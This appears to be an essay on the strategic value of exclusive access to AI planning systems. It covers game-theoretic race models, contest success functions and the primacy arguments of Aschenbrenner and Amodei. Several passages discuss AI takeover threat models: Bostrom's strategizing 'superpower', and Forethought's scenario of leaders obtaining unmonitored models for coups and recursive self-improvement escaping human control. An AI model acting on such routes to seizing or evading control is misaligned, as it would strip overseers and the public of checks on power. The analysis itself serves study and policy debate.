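# The strategic value of exclusive access to powerful AI in military and political planning

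## What exclusive access to a planning AI means

A planning AI is an AI system that people use to devise, compare or anticipate military or political courses of action. It may be a general-purpose model that also writes software and summarises documents. An actor has exclusive access when it can use an AI capability and its rivals can use nothing comparable. The strategic value of exclusive access is how much more the capability is worth to the actor than it would be if everyone had it.

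On 9 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic made access to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its date) partly exclusive by releasing it under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone may use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2. In April, the company had similarly limited Mythos Preview to a consortium of technology companies, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported. Intelligence services are among the users. In the press report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), current and former officials describe tests of an earlier Mythos model's potential to hack into highly protected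 foreign networks, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model.

Breaking into networks and planning are different but related skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. The safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos cover cybersecurity and biology, so an ordinary customer of Fable 5.2 probably has much the same planner as a vetted customer of Mythos 5.2. The vetted customer can also break into the other side's networks and plan with intelligence about its forces and intentions.

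### What planning covers

The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the US armed forces' joint doctrine, defines planning as working out how, when and where to use military means to reach given ends at an acceptable risk. Planning is done at several levels, and an AI system could help at each.

For a single operation, the staff must help the commander choose a course of action, such as which bridge to cross and with what force. The doctrine divides this into seven steps. The staff opens the planning, analyses the mission, develops possible courses of action, wargames them (plays each one out against the enemy's likely replies), compares them, obtains the commander's approval and writes the order. For each option, the commander should learn the expected casualties and other losses, the risks, the timeline, the resources required and the probability of success. A planning AI would be used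 mostly in the middle steps, where the staff must invent and test options.

A campaign is a set of operations, some simultaneous and some sequential, that serve a larger aim. US regional commands write campaign plans that turn national guidance into activities, usually without an outside deadline. In a crisis they follow the same process, but events determine how long they have, so a system that can test a hundred variants of a plan overnight would matter more than in an ordinary year.

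The next level up is strategy, which US doctrine defines as a set of ideas for using all the instruments of national power together, including diplomacy and economic pressure as well as troops. A political party's strategy covers which voters to court, which partners to accept and when to force a vote. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists political strategy, propaganda and the search for legal weak points in constitutional safeguards among the uses of advanced AI. Good advice is harder to recognise at this level because a commander knows within days whether a crossing worked, whereas a government may wait a decade to learn whether its strategy did, and cannot go back and try a different one.

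### Absolute and relative value

Suppose a commander has to get her force over a river that has a north bridge and a south bridge. An AI system that plans her supply runs and saves her forty lorries has absolute value, because it saves them whether or not the defender has the same software. A system that forecasts which bridge the defender will guard has relative value, which is the kind that exclusive access protects. Its value depends on the defender being unable to make the equivalent forecast about her. If he had the same system, he could work out which bridge it would recommend to her and wait there.

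Most real uses have both kinds of value. Better logistics saves lorries, but it may also get a force to the river before the enemy, which depends on how good the enemy's logistics is too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in the security agencies, has aims of both kinds. One stated aim is precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, a benefit that does not shrink if other armies achieve it. Another is "technical overmatch" against adversaries, which by definition only one side can have.

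### Degrees of exclusivity

The clearest form of exclusive access is sole possession of a model, where only the holder has the trained parameters and nobody else has built anything as good. Weaker forms are more common, and each can amount to exclusive access if the gap between the holder and everyone else is wide enough.

Two actors may use the same model with different safeguards, as the customers of Fable and Mythos do. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies can use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, while the public later receives a more restricted version. The difference would affect planning when safeguards make the public model refuse a request, such as how to disable a power grid before an attack.

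Exclusive access can also mean earlier access. A lead is the time a rival needs to obtain a capability that the leader already has. Forethought observes that companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a delay of a few months could come to mean a very large gap in ability. Governments can also get access before the public does. An executive order of 2 June 2026, which Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* summarises, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the US government access to certain models before release. The stated purpose is to assess risks to cybersecurity and national security, so the order does not in itself let planners use the models early.

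Even when users get the same model at the same time, those with more computing power have an advantage. They can run more copies of it, and so examine more courses of action or examine each one for longer. Users can already pay for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a fast mode that costs twice the standard rate and, by the company's account, generates text up to two and a half times as quickly. In NSPM-11, the White House gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for the agencies' access to advanced computing, including high-security facilities.

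Private data may be the least visible advantage, and a rival who copied the model would still lack it. A model that anyone can buy will forecast an enemy's movements better if the user can give it satellite images and intercepted messages. A political party with twenty years of canvassing records can ask it better questions about voters than a new party can. The same memorandum orders the agencies to start sharing data and models with one another for missions they have in common.

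### Who holds it

In NSPM-11, the White House seeks exclusive access for the United States and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". The memorandum also acknowledges that in June 2026 American security staff were in some respects worse equipped than private subscribers. It tells agencies to revise their purchasing within 120 days to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff.

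An alliance can hold access jointly. OpenAI is working with NATO's communications agency to give the alliance's core institutions advanced cybersecurity models, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. NATO has put up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month through OpenAI's systems. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators also built and deployed AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help. Sharing access this way strengthens every member, but it also adds places from which a capability can leak.

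In both cases the model belongs to a company. Robert Dees, a retired US Army major general, objects to this arrangement. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) argues that the Pentagon buys access to AI it does not control, which gives a handful of firms an effective veto over how the country may use it. He was writing about a dispute in which Anthropic tried to rule out certain military uses and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. His remedy, open-source models under government control, is debatable, but later events support his point about dependence. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, and within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now. NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be far harder for them to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own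 systems. The government also constrains Anthropic, which restored access to its earlier model Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only after the US government had approved.

The holder may also be a few people inside one of these bodies. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive asks for an unrestricted and unmonitored version on grounds of productivity, or a head of state does so on grounds of national security, and employees are poorly placed to refuse. If AI systems later take over the research, the company no longer needs to give many people access to its best model. The holders' rivals are domestic, such as colleagues, courts and opposition parties. Forethought's argument depends on the holders having more capable AI than these rivals, because if everyone had the same capabilities, different groups could still keep one another in check.

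Outsiders may not draw these distinctions at all, so a government can frighten its rivals with a system it does not have. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the private company DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

### How large the advantage could be

Much of the argument concerns systems that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers define the boundary between the two differently. Patell and Guest avoid the problem by using the term "powerful AI" for AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks.

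Such systems would differ from a very good human staff in number and speed. Forethought estimates that if AI systems matched the human brain in computing efficiency, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each of which might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. That is a large assumption, and Forethought says the dangers it describes require capabilities well beyond those available when it published in April 2025.

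The most extreme form of strategic advantage is a decisive one, a superiority large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A state that wins one war does not have this advantage if its enemies can rearm, and neither does a state that leads in every technology but still fears nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could confer such an advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They still take the idea seriously because a rival government may act on its fear of a decisive advantage whether or not one is possible.

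### The games rivals play

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The two bridges make a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If the commander always goes north, the defender will guard the north bridge, and the commander will then want to go south. With equal stakes at both bridges, the only equilibrium is for each side to pick a bridge by coin toss, because the other side could exploit any habit.

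Relations between states are mostly non-zero-sum. Two states can both gain from trade, and both can lose from a war or from an AI system that one of them built carelessly. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to hold back in developing a powerful AI or to race. Racing means giving up safety or other goods for speed because the other state may get there first. The numbers below are invented. A's result is listed first and B's second, and higher is better.

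| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is for both to race.

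If the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a monopoly turns out to be brief or dangerous to hold, A still wants to race if B does but prefers to hold back if B holds back. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B. With these numbers, A does better by holding back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold back too. The game changed only because of the lower reward for racing alone, which represents the value of being the only one to have the system.

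Trust is hard to keep because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe and arm in response, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody meant to attack. A government that buys computing power for defensive planning looks, from abroad, much like one preparing to dominate. Its rival then thinks the government is less likely to show restraint, and in the coordination game, racing becomes the sensible choice once restraint seems unlikely enough.

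Some strategists conclude that a state should get the most powerful AI first and keep its lead. Others expect the advantage to go to whoever adopts AI faster, by building it into an organisation's data, training, procedures and equipment. Still others think a state should not seek a monopoly, because the attempt could provoke rivals into sabotage or war.

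## Why the advantage depends on rivals lacking the same system

If a rival obtains the same planning AI, some of the advantages it gives its user disappear completely and others only in part. Planning is one of six abilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), says an AI system might use to take control of the world. He calls it "strategizing", which means planning to reach distant goals and overcome opposition. The others are improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. An AI system could be strong in one and weak in the rest, although one that was good at AI research might be able to give itself the skills it lacked.

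According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, he calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He was writing about an AI that pursues its own goals. A military staff using an AI needs far less capability than that, because it only has to plan better than a particular enemy, but it loses its superiority if that enemy installs the same system.

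### What a rival gains by having it too

Faster decisions are valuable mainly because the other side is slower. If the commander at the river can plan a crossing in an hour and the defender needs a day to decide where to send his reserves, she will be across before he reacts. If he can plan as fast as she can, she loses that advantage, and both have less time to check what their systems recommend. Software also can't remove every delay, since her lorries may still need all night to reach the river. Lohn (2025) adds in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that hackers do some of their work slowly on purpose, to avoid detection.

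A staff with an AI system can also examine more options. Suppose the commander's system drafts 200 plans, the defender's staff drafts 100 of similar quality, and whoever has the best plan wins. Each of the 300 plans is equally likely to be the best, so the commander's chance of winning is two thirds. If the defender gets the same system and also drafts 200 plans, the commander's chance falls to a half. But if the defender has only half as much computing time and can draft only 100, the commander's chance stays at two thirds even though both sides use the same model.

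The advantage from predicting an opponent is easier to cancel. If only the commander has a perfect forecast, she always crosses at the unguarded bridge. If the defender knows about her system, he can choose which bridge to guard with the coin toss described earlier, which needs no AI, and she then finds the unguarded bridge only half the time. In practice, armies find it hard to behave randomly because their supply dumps, training and officers' habits push them towards the same choices. An AI system with good intelligence reports could learn these patterns.

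The rival may have weaknesses he does not know about, such as a flaw in the software that runs his railways or a war plan that relies on a single port. With the same system, he can look for them himself. Lohn notes that AI can help attackers write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and help defenders write patches. Defenders can also observe and reconfigure their own networks. But repairing a flaw on thousands of machines can take far longer than finding it, and building a second port takes years, so the attacker keeps some of this advantage until the repairs are finished.

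Persuasion largely cancels out when both sides address the same audience. If two political parties have equally good systems for winning over undecided voters, the voters receive more messages, but neither party gains much on the other.

In bargaining, both sides can gain from a deal, but exclusive access to AI can let one side take most of the gain. Suppose a government would pay up to $100 million for a military base abroad and the host country would accept anything above $40 million. If only the government has an AI system that can estimate the host's minimum, it can offer $41 million and keep nearly all of the $60 million gain. If the host can estimate the government's maximum equally well, they may settle nearer $70 million. The government then pays more, but the two sides are less likely to lose the deal by bluffing.

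An attacker also keeps some element of surprise against a defender with the same model, because the attacker chooses the day and the defender cannot prepare everywhere at once. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports estimates by Rotte and Schmidt from a database of battles since 1600. Surprise raised an attacker's predicted chance of success by about 14 percentage points, and an advantage in intelligence raised it by about 26. These figures are rough, because the historians who rated each army already knew who had won.

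### A formula for the odds

Economists use a contest success function to describe how two sides' strengths turn into chances of winning. A common version is:

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here p is side A's chance of winning, a and b are the effective strengths of sides A and B, and m measures how decisive strength is. Gordon Tullock introduced this form to study rent-seeking, which is competition for favours such as a government licence. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that it also applies to battles, election campaigns and lawsuits. When m is close to zero, the two sides have nearly even chances, even if one is much stronger. As m grows, the stronger side becomes more likely to win.

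Suppose two sides, A and B, are equally strong, and a planning AI doubles the effective strength of whoever has it. If only A has the system, its chance of winning is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3, when m is 1, and 4/(4 + 1), or 4/5, when m is 2. If both have it, both strengths double and A's chance returns to 1/2.

| Who has the system | A's chance when m = 1 | A's chance when m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
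| Only A | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Only B | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A has a motive to acquire the system whatever B does. When m is 2, acquiring it raises A's chance from 1/2 to 4/5 if B has none, and from 1/5 to 1/2 if B already has one. A also has a motive to deny it to B. Once A has the system, a second copy adds nothing in this calculation, but keeping B from getting one holds A's chance at 4/5 instead of 1/2. Denial is worth the same 30 percentage points to a state that cannot build the system, because it keeps that state's chance at 1/2 instead of 1/5. If both acquire the system, each has paid for it and neither has better odds than before, which is one starting point for formal models of races.

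In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) proposes giving the US military certain frontier models before the public gets them, so that it has time to build them into its own systems. The government would pay the companies an "overmatch premium" for the revenue they lose by waiting. The proposal combines two motives, acquiring the capability and delaying other people's access to it, and the premium pays for the delay.

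All of this depends on the size of the gain. If the system raises A's strength by only 10 per cent, A's chance of winning is 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, when m is 1, and about 0.55 when m is 2. A government would hardly start a war for that, although a small gain could still be valuable to a political party that fights hundreds of close contests. Hirshleifer notes that the Lanchester equations, a classic model of combat, correspond to an infinitely large m. The side with the greater effective strength then always wins, so a 10 per cent advantage is enough. There is little evidence on which value of m is realistic. Jia and Skaperdas found few attempts to estimate such functions from real wars, partly because good data on battles are scarce.

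Equal access does not always restore the earlier odds. It does so in Tullock's formula because only the ratio of strengths matters there. Hirshleifer thinks this suits an open battlefield on which both sides have full information and their weapons stay equally effective. Where the loser can retreat to a refuge, or information is poor, he prefers a formula based on the difference between the two strengths:

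p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

In this version, k sets how much the difference in strength affects each side's chance of winning. If the two sides have strengths of 100 and 80 and k is 0.04, the stronger side's chance of winning is about 0.69. If both sides double their strength, the difference grows from 20 to 40 and that chance rises to about 0.83. Under these assumptions, a planning AI that spread to both sides would help whichever was already stronger, so the weaker side would want to prevent anyone from building it.

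### When knowing more can hurt

Much of what a planning AI provides is information, such as where the enemy will go or what he would accept in a settlement. Someone who makes a decision alone cannot lose by learning more, because she can always ignore it. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) explains that private information cannot make its holder worse off in a zero-sum game either. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, and learning more does not take that strategy away.

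In a non-zero-sum game, information can hurt the player who has it, because other players may change their behaviour when they know that player has it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *Value of information in noncooperative games* with two firms that make the same product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If neither firm can see the other's output, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

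If the second firm can see how much the first produces before choosing its own output, and the first firm knows this, the first firm makes 6 units because the second will have to adjust. The second firm's best reply is to make 3. The price falls to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9. The second firm earns 7 less than it did without accurate information about the first firm's output. If it had looked in secret, the first firm would still have made 4 units, and both would still have earned 16.

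The same can happen between two navies that claim a narrow strait. Suppose one navy has an AI system that forecasts the other's movements, and the other knows it. The second navy may commit its ships to entering the strait, expecting the first to foresee this and stay away to avoid a collision. Lehrer and Rosenberg cite earlier work by Neyman showing that a player may prefer not to receive information because the other players would know about it. Other states may likewise refuse to negotiate with a government that has a planning AI, for fear that it can work out how little they would accept.

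*Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, identifies a class of games in which better information benefits every player. For example, two governments that want to avoid an accidental war are both safer if each can tell a missile test from an attack.

*The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2015) shows that when evenly matched rivals in a contest all learn the same facts, the information can help or harm them, depending on how the cost of effort rises as they try harder. Two states that acquire the same planning AI could therefore end up with higher or lower military spending and the same odds of winning as before.

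### Using a secret without giving it away

A state can avoid some of these reactions by keeping its advantage secret, but using the advantage may reveal it. Lehrer and Rosenberg analyse contests that two players repeat many times, in which one player has private information and both see every move.

Suppose a defender has two power stations and knows that one of them has a flaw in its control software, but not which one. An attacker has used her AI system to identify the flawed station. An attack on that station succeeds unless the defender has put his only response team there, and an attack on the other station always fails. In a single attack, she targets the flawed station and he has to guess where to put the team, so she succeeds half the time. Without the AI system's information, she would have to guess too and would succeed a quarter of the time.

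If the attacks continue for years and the defender can guard the flaw but not repair it, he will notice which station the attacker prefers and keep his team there. She can hide what she knows by attacking both stations equally often, but then she succeeds only a quarter of the time, no more often than if she knew nothing. A theorem by Aumann and Maschler, on which Lehrer and Rosenberg build, implies that she cannot do better in the long run. In a short war, she can wait and use the information when it matters most.

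Allied codebreakers faced this problem in the Second World War. At Bletchley Park, the British read many German messages enciphered with Enigma machines. The messages gave the routes of supply ships in the Mediterranean, but if the British had simply sunk ship after ship, the Germans might have suspected their cipher. The British therefore often sent a reconnaissance aircraft within sight of a convoy before attacking it, so that the crews would blame the aircraft. This protected the secret but required extra flights and delayed attacks, and the Allies sometimes had to leave a target alone because they had no plausible cover story.

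The Americans took a larger risk in April 1943, after their codebreakers read the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. American fighters intercepted his aircraft and killed him. Japan might have concluded that its code was broken, and losing that intelligence would have hurt the Americans far more than Yamamoto's death helped them. They spread a story that coastwatchers had spotted the aircraft, and Japan kept using the code.

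Codebreaking also shows that two rivals can have a similar capability without cancelling each other's advantage. While the British were reading German naval messages, German codebreakers were reading an Allied cipher for Atlantic convoys, so each side knew things the other believed were secret. The British eventually learned from decrypted German messages that the convoy cipher was insecure, and the Allies replaced it in June 1943. A defender might similarly use a planning AI to find weaknesses in its own networks.

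A general who relied on a planning AI would have to decide, as the Allies did, when to act on its advice. If she always arrived at whichever bridge was unguarded, the enemy would start to vary his behaviour or look for a leak. The Allies could hide that they had an advantage at all, but AI companies usually announce their best models. A government can more easily hide how it uses a model and what data it supplies. Elbaum expects these data to matter most once rival models are equally good, especially if the data are recent and specific to the place where the forces are fighting.

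### What the formula leaves out

The contest success function treats strength as a single number, and AI can multiply only the forces that a state already has. If A has a tenth of B's strength and m is 1, A's chance of winning is about 9 per cent. An exclusive system that doubles A's strength raises this to about 17 per cent. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a more general objection to Bostrom from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to humans what an elephant is to a mouse.

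Geography can outweigh a good plan. Lohn cites the military rule of thumb that an invading force must be three times the size of the defending force. Economists can represent this by multiplying the defender's strength by 3. An attacker with equal forces then has a 1/4 chance of winning when m is 1. If the attacker alone has a system that doubles her strength, her chance rises to 2/5, so she is still more likely to lose. If the defender gets the system too, her chance falls back to 1/4.

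The basic formula also leaves out how much each side is willing to sacrifice. Hirshleifer uses his difference formula to work through a contest in which effort is equally effective for both sides, but one values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units of effort, while the second commits none and keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. In the battle data that Rotte and Schmidt used to study surprise, better leadership raised the attacker's predicted chance of success by about 45 percentage points and better morale raised it by about 27. They found no significant effect of superior technology. Planning software might improve some of a leader's decisions, but it would do less to improve soldiers' morale.

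Finally, the formula assumes that the system gives good advice. Lohn notes that AI systems state falsehoods confidently and make errors that people find hard to detect. He also warns that attackers can test manipulations on a similar system before using them. A rival with the same planning AI could therefore try deceptions on his own copy until one worked. The side being deceived might then be worse off than if neither side had the system.

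Bad advice from a planning AI can do the most damage before the fighting starts. Suppose a government would rather accept a compromise than fight at even odds, but its AI estimates an 80% chance of victory. The government may then reject the compromise and go to war. If the true odds are even, it has chosen a war that it would have avoided without the system.

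## The view that a state should get there first and keep its lead

Some strategists want their own state to build the most powerful AI before anyone else and then stay ahead, a position called primacy. They expect such a system to provide far more than an advantage in battle. If the first state to build superintelligence could disarm all the others, coming second would be a disaster even for a state that only wanted to be left alone.

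Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for primacy in a 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. The chapter on rivalry between states is *The Free World Must Prevail*. His argument has five steps:

1. AI will come to do most research and planning.
2. Once AI does AI research, a lead of months will grow into a large gap in capability.
3. That gap will give the leader military superiority.
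4. A hostile state with such superiority would use it.
5. One's own side must therefore get there first.

### From automated research to a gap in capability

The argument starts from the kind of system that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His company sells AI, but he used this claim to argue for slowing down.

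Automated research could widen the gap in ability between two states' AI systems even if the lead in time stays the same. Suppose both systems double in ability every six months, and state B is six months behind state A, so A's system is always twice as good as B's. Now suppose A's system learns to do AI research, and its ability starts to double every month. When B's system reaches the same point six months later, A's has doubled six times and is 64 times as good. This assumes that B cannot copy A's work in the meantime and that A does not run short of chips. *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives Aschenbrenner's timetable, in which vastly superhuman systems arrive about a year after AGI.

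Many researchers expect a slower transition, in which several developers have similar systems at every stage. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that one developer could still pull decisively ahead. The value of a lead depends on how much progress fits into it. If technology advances ten times faster than it used to, a three-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year lead at the old pace.

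### From capability to military superiority

Aschenbrenner makes a similar conversion. He expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 or 30 years at the earlier pace. He estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of that size over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

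This is a single case, and technology may not fully explain it. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's weapons had such an extreme effect because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. Rotte and Schmidt also found no significant effect of technology in their battle data, although average battles are weak evidence about a technological gap of several decades.

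A lead of a few months would need a different explanation, because even at ten times the usual pace it amounts to only a few years of progress. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be decisive before anyone had built new armies around them. They might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, direct small drone swarms against its leaders or design new biological weapons. He thinks a state with a lead of a couple of years could even destroy a rival's nuclear forces by finding its submarines, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each missile. Many specialists in nuclear strategy doubt this.

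An industrial boom would supply the interceptors. Aschenbrenner thinks that robots could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. An economy that grew by 30 per cent a year would be almost 14 times its original size after ten years, while one that grew by 3 per cent would be about a third larger. The leading state could then win by having more weapons as well as better ones.

### Why the leader's identity matters

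Aschenbrenner says he does not know what China's leaders intend. He fears them because of their record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan, and because of what superintelligence would let any dictator do. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police officers who could refuse orders. A dictator with robot police, near-perfect lie detection and constant surveillance might never face a coup or an uprising, so his rule could become permanent.

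He also thinks anyone with such power would find it hard not to misuse it. He trusts democracies more because they have ways to correct their errors, and he hopes American constitutional limits would hold. Forethought's scenarios of a takeover from within are a problem for this part of the argument, because a democracy that gets there first can still be overthrown by people inside it.

The other reason to want a large lead is safety. If two states are level, either one would fall behind if it stopped to check whether its AI was under control. Aschenbrenner argues that a state with a two-year lead could pause for six months at a dangerous stage, or put much of its computing power into safety research, and still be ahead. A two-month lead, he argues, would be too short for either. Amodei made a similar point in an interview with ChinaTalk when he defended limits on chip exports to China. If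 the United States and China were equally matched at every stage, he said, it would be rational for both to keep pushing forward, and almost nothing would stop them.

Aschenbrenner proposes a settlement with rival states, but only once the outcome of the race is clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the rivals would accept rules on safety and on limiting the spread of dangerous systems. Until then, he wants American companies to guard their research much more closely, because he expects China to build data centres faster than the United States and to steal the algorithms that China lacks.

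### Amodei's coalition and the limits on slowing down

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would develop the technology quickly, protect its supply chain and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy.

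By September 2026, Amodei wanted the same countries to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asks companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. But he still wants those countries to stay ahead. Any slowdown, he writes, is "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If Chinese developers overtook American ones, he argues, they would run the safety risks that American companies try to avoid. Even if they avoided an accident, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

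Under Amodei's rule, a country can give up part of its lead to do safety work. If American companies are seven months ahead and use four months for safety work while China continues at full speed, they will still be three months ahead. To protect the lead, he would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China, tighten security at AI companies and stop unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. American companies may be able to slow down for longer than their lead suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies learn so much from American models that an American slowdown would slow them too.

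In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without much human control. Aschenbrenner argues that this process turns a short lead into a decisive one. Amodei is therefore asking the leading country to hold back its main source of advantage, and that restraint would be hard to sustain if its rivals did not do the same.

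Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers neglect safety, and that recent incidents at American companies hardly show that those companies are careful to prevent the same risks. If Shultz is right, the safety argument justifies a lead only for a country that would use it to be more careful.

### Moving faster to end the uncertainty

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives a different reason for moving fast. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Such a government assumes the worst and may strike before it falls behind. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty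 about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Faster development would shorten the uncertain period, and the AGI could then help. Kreps describes AGI as an engine of prediction and planning. A government considering a blockade could use it to simulate how the other side's public would react, or whether an ally would be drawn in. If rival governments ran such simulations on separate systems but used common standards, they might reach similar forecasts and misread each other less often.

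Kreps does not support a monopoly and rejects the idea of AGI as a "secret weapon" for whoever gets there first. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it. Her proposal also works better if progress is fairly steady. If systems could go from human-level to far beyond it in a few months, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible, published test results could be badly out of date within two months.

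### Official statements of the aim

American officials adopted parts of the argument before Aschenbrenner wrote his essay. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US race to acquire AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

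The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 has a more immediate aim, which is military dominance through an "AI-first" force. One of its projects covers AI agents for tasks that range from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, wrote in the strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, which means AI whose behaviour does not fully match its users' intentions. In September, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

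China's government also wants to lead. In its 2017 plan for AI, the State Council set out to build a first-mover advantage and to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for AI to support military command and wargaming. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing, describes strategists who saw AI as a chance to overtake the United States. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students the same year that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly.

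In its diplomacy, China presents itself as an opponent of primacy. In a position paper submitted to the United Nations in 2021, it urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an effort to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". These statements suit a country that is behind, so they are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead. The 2017 plan is also weak evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, because a government can want the best AI industry without expecting it to disarm anyone.

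### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

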